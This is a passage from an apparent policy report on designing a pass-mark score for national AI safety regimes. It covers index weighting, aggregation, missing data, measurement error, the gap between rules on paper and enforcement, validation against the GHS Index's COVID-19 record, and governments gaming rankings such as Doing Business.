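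Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured this kind of influence in six published indices. Their measure is the share of the variance in final scores that would disappear, on average, if one indicator had the same value everywhere. This share is V[E(y | x)] / V(y), where y is the final score, x is the indicator, E is the average and V is the variance.

Correlation between indicators also changes how much each one influences the overall score. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, giving each equal weight. Suppose the three scores vary equally, teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and neither is correlated with publications. Teaching and administration then each have nearly three times as much influence on the overall rating as publications.

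In the UN's 2009 Human Development Index, the weights of the four indicators ranged from 11 to 33 percent. Yet fixing any one of them would have removed roughly 80 percent of the variation in countries' scores, because countries that did well on one indicator tended to do well on the others. In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same weight, but one accounted for about two-thirds of the variation and the other for less than a tenth.

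An index maker can't always give each indicator its intended influence by choosing better weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights this would require in five of the indices. In four, some weights would have had to be negative, so a country would have lost points for doing better on those indicators.

An AI safety score could easily have the same problem. Countries with detailed statutes probably also tend to have reporting rules and testing institutes, so those indicators would reinforce one another. If enforcement varied independently of them, it would affect the score less than its weight suggests.

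### The Tortoise index with different weights

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) tested the weights of the Global AI Index, a ranking of 62 countries by AI capacity from the British news company Tortoise Media. The 2023 edition is a weighted average of seven components, with weights ranging from 4 percent for government strategy to 26 percent for research.

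When the researchers moved just one percentage point of weight from the operating environment to infrastructure, Canada and South Korea swapped 5th and 6th place.

They then drew random weights many times and built a new ranking from how often each country outscored each of the others. One version allowed any weights. Another kept the weights in Tortoise's order of importance, with research first and government strategy last.

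| Country | Published rank | Any random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | Below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | Below 10 | 6 |
| Finland | 10 | 8 | Below 10 |

Unrestricted random weights reversed the published order of about 30 percent of country pairs. That test is rather severe, since it includes weights that nobody would defend, but weights that followed Tortoise's own order of importance still reversed 26 percent of pairs.

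The leading countries are so far ahead that the choice of weights hardly affects their ranks. It matters more further down, where South Korea can rank 4th or 9th depending on the weights. This is a problem for a pass mark, which would be more likely to fall there than between China and Singapore.

Campello and colleagues also found that the research scores correlated strongly, at about 0.85, with those for commercial ventures and development. Tortoise nonetheless gave research the largest weight, so it was partly counting the same strength several times.

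### When strength should offset weakness

Regime A has strict duties, good outside testing and a strong power to block releases, but hardly enforces any of it. Regime B is fairly good at everything.

| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | 90 | 65 |
| Outside testing | 90 | 65 |
| Power to block | 90 | 65 |
| Enforcement | 10 | 65 |
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 65 |
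| Minimum | 10 | 65 |

The arithmetic mean adds the four scores and divides by four, which puts A ahead. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root, so one low score lowers the result more than it would in the arithmetic mean: (90 × 90 × 90 × 10)^(1/4) = 52. The minimum is the lowest score. The geometric mean and the minimum both put B ahead.

Whether A's strengths should make up for its weakness depends on whether the components can substitute for one another. A government laboratory and an independent auditor can both discover that a model is dangerous, so a country with an excellent laboratory may need less from its auditors, and averaging those two scores is reasonable. But a strict duty can't replace inspections, because a developer that expects no inspection can ignore the duty.

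An arithmetic mean gives an extra point of enforcement the same value whatever the other scores are. This can be wrong when factors interact. In an ecological example from the OECD, several acidifying pollutants together do much more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, enforcing AI rules matters more when the duties they impose are strict.

The geometric mean gives governments a stronger incentive to improve their weakest area. Under the arithmetic mean, A would gain 2.5 points by raising either its duties from 90 to 100 or its enforcement from 10 to 20. Under the geometric mean, the stricter duties would add 1.4 points and the better enforcement would add 9.8. The UN switched the Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 to make it harder for countries to offset weakness in one area with strength in another.

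They can still do so to some extent. If the pass mark were 60 on the geometric mean, A could pass by raising its enforcement score to just 18.

The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. Prabhakar and colleagues, who use arithmetic means, number their grades from 1 to 5 and caution that the steps between grades aren't necessarily equal. On that scale, a regime with grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has a geometric mean of 3.3, which is higher than the mean of 3 for a regime with four 3s. If the assessors numbered the same grades from 0 to 4, the first regime would have a geometric mean of 0 and the second would have 2.

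The handbook also describes methods that prevent offsetting by counting how many indicators each country scores higher on. These wouldn't help here, because A scores higher than B on three of the four indicators.

Separate minimums deal with the problem more directly. The club could require at least 50 on every component and an average of at least 60. Country A would fail on enforcement no matter how good its statute became, and the club could tell A's government exactly what to fix.

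Each added minimum makes it more likely that measurement error will exclude a good regime. Suppose every component score has a standard error (the typical size of a random error) of 4 points, and the errors are independent. If the club required at least 60 on each of the four components, B would fail about 36 percent of the time, even though it deserves 65 on each. If the club instead required at least 50 on each and an average of at least 60, B would fail less than 1 percent of the time. The club should therefore set the minimums low enough that only a regime with a serious weakness is likely to miss one.

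### Missing data

Suppose a country scores 80, 70 and 60 on three components, and the club has no information about enforcement. If the club leaves enforcement out, the average is 70. If it uses other countries' average enforcement score, say 40, the result is 62.5. If it scores enforcement as zero, the result is 52.5. With a pass mark of 60, the country's admission depends on how the club treats missing data.

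The right rule depends on why the data are missing. A document may be lost for reasons unrelated to how strict a country is, but a government with few inspections has a reason not to publish the number, much as people with high incomes are less likely to report them in surveys. The OECD handbook warns that no statistical test can detect this kind of gap and that most methods of filling gaps assume it doesn't exist. It quotes two statisticians who called filling gaps "both seductive and dangerous", because it can make a data set look complete when it isn't.

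A more careful method is to fill each gap with several plausible values and calculate a score for each, to show the uncertainty. Here the score could range from 52.5 to 77.5, which is too wide to decide on without the enforcement records.

Some index makers, such as Tortoise, give less weight to indicators with poor data. This makes a ranking more reliable but favours whatever is easy to count. A club that did the same would probably give a lot of weight to published statutes and little to enforcement.

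### How sure the club can be at the cut-off

The club needs to define what a pass mark of 60 means before anyone can judge whether a country has reached it. It could describe a regime that it would only just accept, including the regime's duties, powers and enforcement record, have assessors score that regime with the rubric they use for countries, and set the pass mark at that score.

Now suppose a country scores 62 and the standard error is 4. The score is half a standard error above the pass mark of 60. If errors follow a normal distribution and the club knows nothing else about the country, there is about a 31 percent chance that the true value is below 60.

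The club usually also knows something about how applicants' true scores are distributed. If they average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, a measured score of 62 is more likely to be too high than too low. The best estimate of the country's true score drops to 60.3, and the chance that it is below the pass mark rises to 46 percent.

How sure the club needs to be that a country is strict enough depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that admitting a lax country does c times as much harm as excluding a strict one. Admission then has the lower expected harm only if the probability that the country is strict enough is greater than c / (1 + c). If admitting a lax country is four times as bad, the club needs to be 80 percent sure, which, without other information, means requiring a score of at least 63.4. To be 95 percent sure, it would have to require 66.6, which a country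 with a true score of 62 would reach only about one time in eight.

Comparisons between applicants are even less reliable, because both scores contain errors. If the club admits a country that scores 62 and rejects one that scores 58, and each score has a standard error of 4, there is about a 24 percent chance that the rejected country is stricter.

These calculations need a credible standard error, and most AI indices don't publish one. The Worldwide Governance Indicators, which the World Bank publishes on matters such as corruption and the rule of law, have long come with a margin of error for each country. They combine many sources with an unobserved components model, which treats each source as a noisy measurement of something nobody can observe directly. Less noisy sources get more weight. On a scale where countries' true values have a standard deviation of 1, the OECD gives the variance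 of a country's estimate as:

variance = 1 / (1 + the sum of 1/σ² over all sources)

Here σ² is the variance of a source's error. If each source has an error variance of 1, a country's standard error is 0.5 with three sources and 0.25 with 15. For a country whose estimate is exactly average, the 90 percent range runs from about the 21st to the 79th percentile with three sources, and from about the 34th to the 66th with 15. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a middling rank can be very imprecise.

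The formula assumes that the sources make independent errors. If 15 sources all rely on the same ministry's website, the true margin is much wider. The margin also leaves out consistent mistakes, such as counting cybersecurity laws as AI safety laws.

Well-known indices have similar trouble telling countries apart. Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2012), in *The tyranny of international index rankings*, re-estimated the World Bank's Doing Business index, the Human Development Index and Freedom House's ratings with a method that allows for uncertainty in the scores. They concluded that ranking every adjacent country was "rather courageous", though they didn't fault the indicators. In the University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great political significance*, Moene says he and his colleagues found it "almost impossible to separate the countries from each other". The university reports that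 the World Bank has since presented its rankings with slightly less certainty.

A club could admit countries that score above 66.6, reject those below 53.4, and send the rest to a panel that reads their laws and questions their regulators. Both limits are 1.645 standard errors from the pass mark. The panel would then decide the cases where the index is least reliable, although it might have to review many applicants. Prabhakar and colleagues likewise advise against reading anything into small differences until researchers know how well assessors agree and have tried other weights and rules for missing data.

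### The same country in different editions

The errors that Oxford Insights corrected in January 2026 had distorted some results a lot. Cruz reported enough of the original December results in the Philippine newspaper *BusinessWorld* to compare the two versions.

| | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China, rank | 6 | 8 |
| South Korea, rank | 8 | 5 |
| Philippines, rank | 49 | 43 |
| Vietnam, rank | 57 | 45 |
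| Philippines, governance score | 70.84 | 83.34 |

China's fall from 6th to 8th came from corrections to the index, not from a change in Chinese policy. The correction to the Philippines' governance score was much larger. A club with a governance pass mark of 75 would have rejected the Philippines in December and admitted it in January.

It is still unclear how much of China's rise from 23rd in the 2024 edition came from Iida and colleagues' new method. To find out, someone would have to rescore the 2024 evidence with the 2025 method, much as Kruse and colleagues did for earlier years of the EPS index. The difference between China's rescored rank and 23rd would be the effect of the method, and the rest of the rise would come from new policies or better evidence about old ones.

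A club could catch some errors by showing applicants their draft scores and evidence before it decides. It would also have to rescore existing members whenever it changed the method, and some might then fall below the pass mark even though their laws hadn't changed. The club would have to expel them, give them time to adapt, or hold new applicants to a stricter standard than existing members.

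## Rules on paper and rules enforced

A country could reach any such pass mark with laws that nobody enforces. AI laws are too new to show how often that happens, but economists have measured it for business permits. For years the World Bank collected two figures on how long it takes a firm to get a permit, one from lawyers and other experts, based on the rules, and one from firms that had applied.

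### Official waits and actual waits

The experts' figures went into *Doing Business*, an annual World Bank index that ranked about 190 countries on how they regulate companies. The experts read a description of an imaginary firm and estimated how long it would need if it followed every rule. The firms' figures come from the Bank's Enterprise Surveys, in which managers report how long they waited. A survey covers 150 to 360 firms in a smaller economy and 1,200 to 1,800 in a larger one, according to LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015).

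Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2010), in *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators*, compared official times with the times firms reported for operating licences, construction permits and imports in more than 100 countries. The median official time for a construction permit was 210 days, while firms reported waiting 59 days on average. According to LIRNEasia, the medians were 177 and 30 days in the published version, *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015). In that version, they concluded that the official figure "does not summarize even modestly well the experience of firms".

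A gap of this size matters to a club because it varies between countries, so official times don't put them in the right order. *Doing Business*, an outside review that the World Bank commissioned, found almost no correlation between the official time needed to start a business and the time firms reported (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues 2021). For construction permits, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett estimated how waits change as the official time rises from 77 days to 601. The wait grows by only 2.7 days for a firm among the fastest quarter, but by 130 days for one among the slowest tenth. All of that 130-day increase comes at the lower end of the official range. When a country cut its official times, the waits that firms reported were as likely to rise as to fall.

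Waiting times also varied widely among firms in the same country. Ecuador's official time to start a business was 65 days. Among 265 firms there that had obtained an operating licence, the fastest tenth waited at most a day and the slowest tenth at least 60 days. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett say that such rules create room for "deals", in which the outcome depends partly on a firm's connections, bribes or hired fixers. Bribes are more common where the gap between official and actual times is larger, according to a World Bank article on the same surveys.

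A national AI regulator might supervise only three or four frontier developers. If it enforced every requirement against a foreign company but let a national champion ignore the inconvenient ones, a single country score would not show how strictly either company was regulated.

*Doing Business* is partly defensible because the two surveys measure different things, so their figures can differ and both be accurate. As Alfaro and colleagues explain, the experts counted every step in starting a business and allowed at least one day for each step that a firm couldn't complete online. The managers reported only how long an operating licence took. The imaginary firm was usually a manufacturer in the largest business city, while the real ones include shops and services across the country. Firms that gave up on a permit presumably don't report a time.

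These differences could explain much of the gap in days, but they don't as easily explain why firms' waits didn't fall when official times did. The two measures also agree fairly well on customs clearance where the official time is short, but the relationship disappears where it is long. This is a problem for a club, which would rely on the texts of demanding rules.

### Whether the state can do what its laws say

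*Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019) found that 83 percent of Malaysian firms and 94 percent of Sudanese firms got their construction permits within 15 days. That speed may well reflect an efficient office in Malaysia, but in Sudan it more likely means that nobody looked at the plans.

To separate the two, Kar and colleagues used 136 surveys with at least 30 firms each, along with an index of state capability that they built from the Worldwide Governance Indicators. Their simplest model links 100 extra days of official procedure to an 8-point drop in the percentage of firms that get a permit within 15 days. Another model lets the effect depend on how capable the state is:

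change in quick permits, in percentage points = 7 − 3 × state capability

State capability is scored from about 0 to 8. In countries that score 6, an extra 100 days in the official time for a permit is associated with an 11-percentage-point drop in the share of permits issued quickly, so stricter rules do slow firms down. In countries that score 1, the same increase is associated with a 4-point rise. Kar and colleagues think that rules too demanding for a weak state push firms and officials into evasion, so compliance falls as the rules get stricter.

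The evidence for that reversal is thin, because the 7 in the formula is not statistically distinguishable from zero. There is better evidence that rules have more effect in capable states. Most countries with frontier AI developers have fairly capable governments, and the EPS index, which also ignores enforcement, predicts emission cuts in OECD countries. A score built from legal texts would probably measure strictness better in Germany than in a country with weak institutions, where a company trying to avoid strict rules would look first.

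### What counts as implementation in GIRAI

GIRAI's second edition is the broadest attempt to separate AI policy from practice. The Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases where a country had an active framework on one of the index's subjects. In the Global South, the figure was 45 percent.

Evidence of implementation can be an institution, an oversight mechanism, a programme, a standard, a monitoring system, a budget, a consultation or some other concrete action. South Korea's AI Basic Act would count as implemented once the science ministry had a budget for it, even though the ministry is generally holding off on fines. The 55 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often governments make anyone comply. Other errors understate enforcement, since a local expert can't record a confidential investigation.

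Governments seem to implement the easy things first, such as training courses, which a ministry can run without confronting anyone. In Africa, the implementation rate is about 66 percent for frameworks on labour and skills and 20 percent for those on ethics and sustainability. Worldwide, 55 countries have frameworks on children's rights and AI, and 27 of them show evidence of implementation.

Governments also act without frameworks. On AI literacy, 71 countries have a framework but 106 show some activity, so at least 35 are active in ways that a review of their policies would miss. The same can happen with frontier AI. The United Kingdom has an institute that tests models, but its work does not raise the country's trial score, which is 0.

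The implementation rate in the Global South may be low partly because more of its frameworks are non-binding. Non-binding frameworks make up 78 percent of the cases there, compared with 42 percent in the Global North, and a regulator cannot enforce a national strategy. A club would need to know the implementation rate for binding duties on developers alone.

### The short record on frontier AI

By December 2026, regulators had had very little time to enforce rules on frontier models. New York's law was not yet in force, and South Korea's grace period was due to last until at least January 2027. The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was four months old, and California's law had applied for eleven months. Only a few developers were subject to either.

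Four months without a fine is very weak evidence about whether a regulator enforces its rules. Suppose a diligent regulator announces about one case a year on average and a negligent one announces none. The diligent regulator still has a 72 percent chance of announcing nothing in its first four months. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely would put the chance that the regulator was negligent at only 58 percent after four months without a case. After three years without one, the chance would be 95 percent, unless every developer had obeyed the rules.

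Staff and budgets are easier to observe than enforcement, and they at least show whether a regulator could enforce the law. An agency with two engineers can't check the safety tests of five large companies. But a headcount often includes people who write guidance or promote the local AI industry. It also doesn't measure how rigorously inspectors question companies, and five rigorous inspectors are more useful than 50 who never ask a hard question.

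Much of the more useful evidence is confidential. A regulator can demand documents from a developer or test the developer's model without announcing it, and the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. California exempts developers' incident reports from public-records requests, and the state's first anonymized summary of them isn't due until 2027.

A delayed launch is hard to interpret too. A company may hold a model back in Europe because of the AI Act, privacy law, a shortage of chips or a bug. Enforcement may be most effective when an official privately persuades a developer to add a safeguard before release, but the public then sees only a smooth launch.

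Unlike an outside index maker, a club has something applicants want, so it could require them to disclose, in confidence, how many safety reports their regulator received, how many it sent back, and what the developers changed as a result. A regulator that had accepted every report without asking any questions would need to explain why.

### The country that came first

Another way to check a score is to see how countries fare when the kind of event it covers happens. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, against a world average of 40.2. COVID-19 arrived within months, and the United States had a high death rate.

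The GHS Index's reply, *The U.S. and COVID-19*, says that ranking first never meant the United States was ready, and that capacity does little good if leaders don't use it. It points out that the country ranked 175th on access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. The index had therefore recorded two serious weaknesses, but the country's strengths in laboratories and disease surveillance outweighed them in the total score.

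One country proves little, but *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared preparedness scores with reported deaths across many countries in the first half of 2020. Global Health Security index scores had a correlation of 0.31 with deaths per million, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to report slightly more deaths. The Joint External Evaluation, a second measure of preparedness, did no better, with a correlation of 0.37. Although the two measures had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, this agreement was not evidence that either could predict deaths.

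Later studies were more favorable to the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom changed from positive to negative as the pandemic went on. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute much of the original result to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in the countries with high scores.

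Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for under-reporting and age in 183 countries. Two of the authors, Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, had also worked on the index. To avoid relying on official COVID-19 figures, which some countries understated by a factor of 50 or more, they used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at American rates for their age:

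mortality ratio = excess deaths / sum over age groups of (US death rate × population)

Imagine­ary countries A and B each have 10 million people and 27,000 excess deaths. Assume the American death rate is 1 per 1,000 below age 65 and 14 per 1,000 above it. At those rates, country A, with 2 million older people, would have 36,000 deaths, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.75. Country B, with 300,000 older people, would have 13,900, so its ratio is 1.94. Country B did much worse, even though the crude death rates are identical.

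| Study | Countries | Measure of deaths | Correlation with GHS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* | Worldwide | Deaths per million, first half of 2020 | 0.31 |
| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and UK | Deaths per person, early in the pandemic | 0.52 |
| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and UK | Deaths per person, by July 2021 | −0.55 |
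| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess deaths, 2020–2021 | 0.11 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess deaths adjusted for age, 2020–2021 | −0.39 |

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how each correction changes the link between GHS scores and deaths. Over the first 300 days, a 10 percent higher GHS score was associated with about 3 percent more reported deaths. The study's adjustment for missing data changed this to 7 percent fewer deaths, and adjustment for age changed it to 10 percent fewer. Only the last result came close to statistical significance.

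The more favourable conclusion is still far from secure. Ledesma and colleagues couldn't reproduce their result with excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of mortality. Seven linked higher scores to more deaths, three linked them to fewer, and three found no link, with one study counted twice because its result reversed over time. These counts don't settle much, because the same flaw in the data can distort the results of several studies.

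Even a correlation of −0.39 means that the score accounts for only about 15 percent of the differences between countries. One component of the index, a general measure of government effectiveness, had a stronger correlation on its own, at −0.60. Having an emergency plan had a correlation of −0.23, and holding exercises to practise the plan had a correlation of −0.12, which could be due to chance.

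The GHS Index may mostly have identified rich, well-run countries. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries and found that those with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and was mostly no longer statistically significant. A modest effect is easy to miss in groups that small, and Ledesma and colleagues did find a link after adjusting for national income. But a club would often have to choose between countries at similar levels of development, where the evidence for the index is weakest.

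The index's success in predicting everyday harm before the pandemic did not guarantee that it would predict harm in a rare disaster. PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, had found that the share of deaths from communicable diseases was 4.8 percent lower for each 10-point rise in the score, which made the index look sound.

### Why AI outcomes are harder to count

COVID-19 hit nearly every country within months and killed millions of people, which made it an unusually good test. An equally good test of AI rules would require a disaster on a similar scale, which nobody should hope for. Suppose lax regimes have a 1 percent chance of an AI disaster each year and strict ones half that. If 20 countries of each kind were observed for ten years, we would expect two disasters in the lax group and one in the strict group. But the strict group would still have roughly a 40 percent chance of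 having at least as many disasters as the lax group.

Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but the counts depend on reporting, as they do in GIAIS. ComplexDiscovery, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that recorded AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Part of that rise may reflect wider use of AI. A law that requires developers to report incidents will also raise the count, so a country could look more dangerous because its reporting rule is working. The early COVID-19 studies had the same problem, since countries with good laboratories identified more of their deaths from the virus.

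Epidemiologists could correct for under-reporting by estimating excess deaths, because governments count deaths whether or not anyone diagnoses the cause. Researchers have no similarly complete count for AI harms. To estimate excess fraud or cyberattacks, they would need to know how many would have happened without AI, and many victims of these crimes never report them.

It is also unclear which country a harm should count against. A developer could train a model in country A and run it in country B, and a criminal in C could use it to rob people in D. Counting the harm against D would penalize a country that never regulated the developer. Counting it against A makes more sense for a club concerned with developers, but too few countries have frontier developers for any statistical test.

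### Substitutes for outcomes

A club could look for signs that come before a disaster. Inspection results are the most direct, if the inspectors are independent. Kar and colleagues cite a 2013 study of environmental audits in which the pollution that firms reported had very little relation to what they emitted, and the reported figures clustered just below the legal limit. A club should be suspicious if AI developers' own risk scores similarly cluster just below the level that triggers extra safeguards. It could send a second team to repeat a sample of a regulator's inspections and check whether both teams find the same faults.

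The club could also test the models. Suppose testers need two hours to get weapons advice out of a typical model made in country A and 40 hours for one made in country B. B's rules could explain the difference, but so could a more careful company in B. Developers also tend to sell the same model in many countries, so A's developer may have added safeguards to satisfy B's regulator. The club would learn more from testing a model before and after a regulator demanded changes, because the company and the product would be the same.

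Developers' behaviour before and after a rule takes effect is another possible sign. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in 2025, ComplexDiscovery reports. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect the same year. The drop doesn't show that the act made developers more secretive, or even that it failed, because much of the documentation it requires goes to regulators and business customers, while the index covers what the public can see.

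Companies' own accounts are no easier to use. The G7 countries back a voluntary scheme in which developers describe how they manage risks, but its flexible format makes the answers hard to compare, according to Brookings. In a survey reported in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), 33 percent of organizations said that the voluntary American risk management framework influenced how they handle AI. A score that counts only binding law would leave that framework out. But organizations can report being influenced by it without having made a difficult change, such as delaying a product.

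A fairer before-and-after comparison would include developers that the rule doesn't cover. If covered developers went from 10 days of outside testing per model to 25, and similar uncovered ones went from 10 to 18, the rule would explain about 7 of the 15 extra days. California's revenue threshold of $500 million creates two such groups, although the companies above it differ from those below it in many ways besides their legal duties. The sample is also tiny. With five covered developers, the average would rise from 10 days to 25 if one company increased its testing to 85 days and the other four changed nothing.

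## How governments respond when a score has consequences

A club that relied on any of these signs would also give governments a reason to produce them. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a central bank uses them to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this idea, known as Goodhart's law, its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The size of a country's AI regulator may be a fair sign of how seriously its government takes safety, but it would stop being one if the club awarded points for staff and ministries moved people onto the regulator's payroll in response.

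The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained part of this in 1991 with a model of an employee who has several tasks. If the employer pays only for the tasks it can measure, even an honest employee shifts effort to them from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test results may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom also showed that a fixed wage can work better than rewarding only the measurable part of a job. A club can't easily follow that approach, because it exists to offer a strong reward for passing.

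### A small model of a pass mark

Suppose a club's score weights rules on paper at 0.7 and practice at 0.3, with each marked out of 100. Each point for rules on paper takes a government 1 unit of effort, for drafting and passing laws. Each point for practice takes 6, because the government has to hire engineers, inspect companies and sometimes overrule them.

score = 0.7 × paper + 0.3 × practice

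cost = paper + 6 × practice

Raising the total score by one point takes about 1.4 units through paper and 20 through practice, so a government starting from nothing will raise its paper score first. If the pass mark is 60, the country can join with about 86 points on paper and no enforcement. At a pass mark of 80, it needs about 33 points in practice even with full marks on paper, which add only 70 to the total.

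| Regime | Paper | Practice | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach 60 | 86 | 0 | 60 | 86 |
| Cheapest way to reach 80 | 100 | 33 | 80 | 300 |
| Plain statute, strong enforcement | 70 | 90 | 76 | 610 |

The pass mark therefore has to be higher than the 70 points a country can earn on paper. Entry also has to be worth more to a government than the cost of real compliance. A government that values entry at 250 units would join if the pass mark were 60 but stay out if it were 80.

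Even the higher mark is a poor test of practice, because the country in the last row fails even though it enforces its rules far better than the one above it and spends twice as much. A separate minimum for practice would help. If the club required at least 50 for practice as well as 80 overall, the cheapest way to get in would be to score 93 on paper and 50 in practice, at a cost of 393. Changing the weights would help less, since practice would need more than six-sevenths of the total weight before improving it became the cheaper way to gain a point.

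A pass mark can also reduce enforcement. Suppose a country spends a fixed budget of 200 units to earn 50 points for its written rules and 25 for enforcement, giving it an overall score of 42.5. It can reach a pass mark of 60 on the same budget by raising its points for written rules to about 77 and letting those for enforcement fall to about 20.5. Holmström and Milgrom described this kind of shift in effort.

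Faking the evidence may be cheaper still. In the model, the 33 points of practice needed to reach 80 cost 200 units. Suppose a government could invent the inspection records for 20 units, and the only penalty if caught was losing access worth 400. With a 10 percent chance of detection, faking would have an expected cost of 60. Honest enforcement would be cheaper only if the club caught more than 45 percent of fakers. Making access more valuable doesn't solve this by itself, because it attracts fakers as well as countries willing to comply.

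Computer scientists study similar problems under the name strategic classification. In a 2016 model by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, an assessor announces a rule for accepting applicants, who then spend money or effort changing their features to pass. The assessor should anticipate those changes, and often needs a stricter rule than it would if applicants didn't respond. Smitha Milli and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a stricter rule also burdens applicants who were already good enough. In the club's case, a country with 50 on paper and 80 in practice scores 59. It would have to add 30 points of legislation to reach 80, even if its existing laws worked well.

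Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan distinguished effort that improves an applicant from effort that only improves its score. Which kind a scoring rule encourages depends on how difficult each is and how much it raises the score. A club scoring its applicants would have to guess at the difficulty, which varies by country, and governments would have little reason to reveal it.

### Governments that set out to climb a ranking

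The World Bank's *Doing Business* index, whose official waiting times poorly matched firms' experience, is the best-documented case of governments responding to a score. The Bank wanted governments to respond. A 2005 staff paper observed that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win", and the Bank published its first full ranking the following year.

For *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Doshi, Kelley and Simmons collected English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the index. In half of those countries, an official had publicly named a target rank. Indonesia's president wanted to rise from 109th to 40th. Russia's president had set a goal of 20th place by 2018, up from 120th in 2011.

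More than 50 countries had committees that used the index's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries rose 11 places on average, while the others fell 13. They carried out more reforms and gained more from each one, about 1.03 places compared with 0.55 elsewhere. The committees may have picked reforms for the points, or they may simply have been better at reform. Doshi and colleagues take no position on the quality of the reforms. The governments that set up committees were also probably keener to begin with.

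The ranking carried no formal reward, but officials believed that investors paid attention to it. To test this belief, Doshi and colleagues asked 150 American investment professionals about an unnamed emerging economy. All of them saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Some were also told that the country ranked 30th on *Doing Business*, some were told 130th, and the rest saw no rank. The 30th-place group's willingness to recommend investing was about one point higher than the 130th-place group's on a seven-point scale. Compared with no rank, the good rank made no clear difference and the bad one lowered the answers by almost a point. This helps explain why a finance minister would fear a low rank, though the experiment doesn't show that ranks change actual investment.

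India held the rank of 130 used in the experiment. After Narendra Modi became prime minister in 2014, he promised to raise the country to 50th place, and later to 30th. Within about a month of his announcement, a government department had published 46 proposals that followed the components of the *Doing Business* index almost exactly. One of the resulting reforms cut the time to register a business from 27 days to 1. Officials also lobbied the index's team for a better result, and the central government started ranking India's own states. India later rose 30 places in one year and entered the top 100 for the first time. Modi gave a speech about the rise, and his opponent Rahul Gandhi said the government should ask Indians whether doing business had become any easier.

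### Changing the data instead of the rules

Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, warned publicly in 2018 that frequent changes in method had moved countries up and down the Doing Business ranking. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he says later events proved him right to worry about how easily the rankings could be manipulated.

In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions of the World Bank's Doing Business report, and the Bank soon stopped publication. Auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight of those said they had done so, according to the Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). The team had made 112 changes across three editions after circulating the drafts within the Bank. Only nine of those changes lacked a properly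 documented reason, and they were the irregularities that staff had reported. A rule requiring a written reason for every score change would have either exposed these nine or forced somebody to invent a reason.

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), describes how the Bank's leaders became involved in China's score while they were asking member countries, including China, for more capital. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly that the ranking didn't reflect their country's reforms. China had ranked 78th the year before, and the draft of the 2018 edition put it 85th. One aide to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, was dismayed to hear that the results were looking poor.

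Kim's aides asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have raised China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that option for political reasons. The team also considered using only the better of China's two surveyed cities, but this would have helped other countries too. A few managers then looked for answers they could plausibly change without affecting anyone else, and found three, on starting a business, legal rights and taxes. Changing them added nearly one point to China's score and returned the country to 78th.

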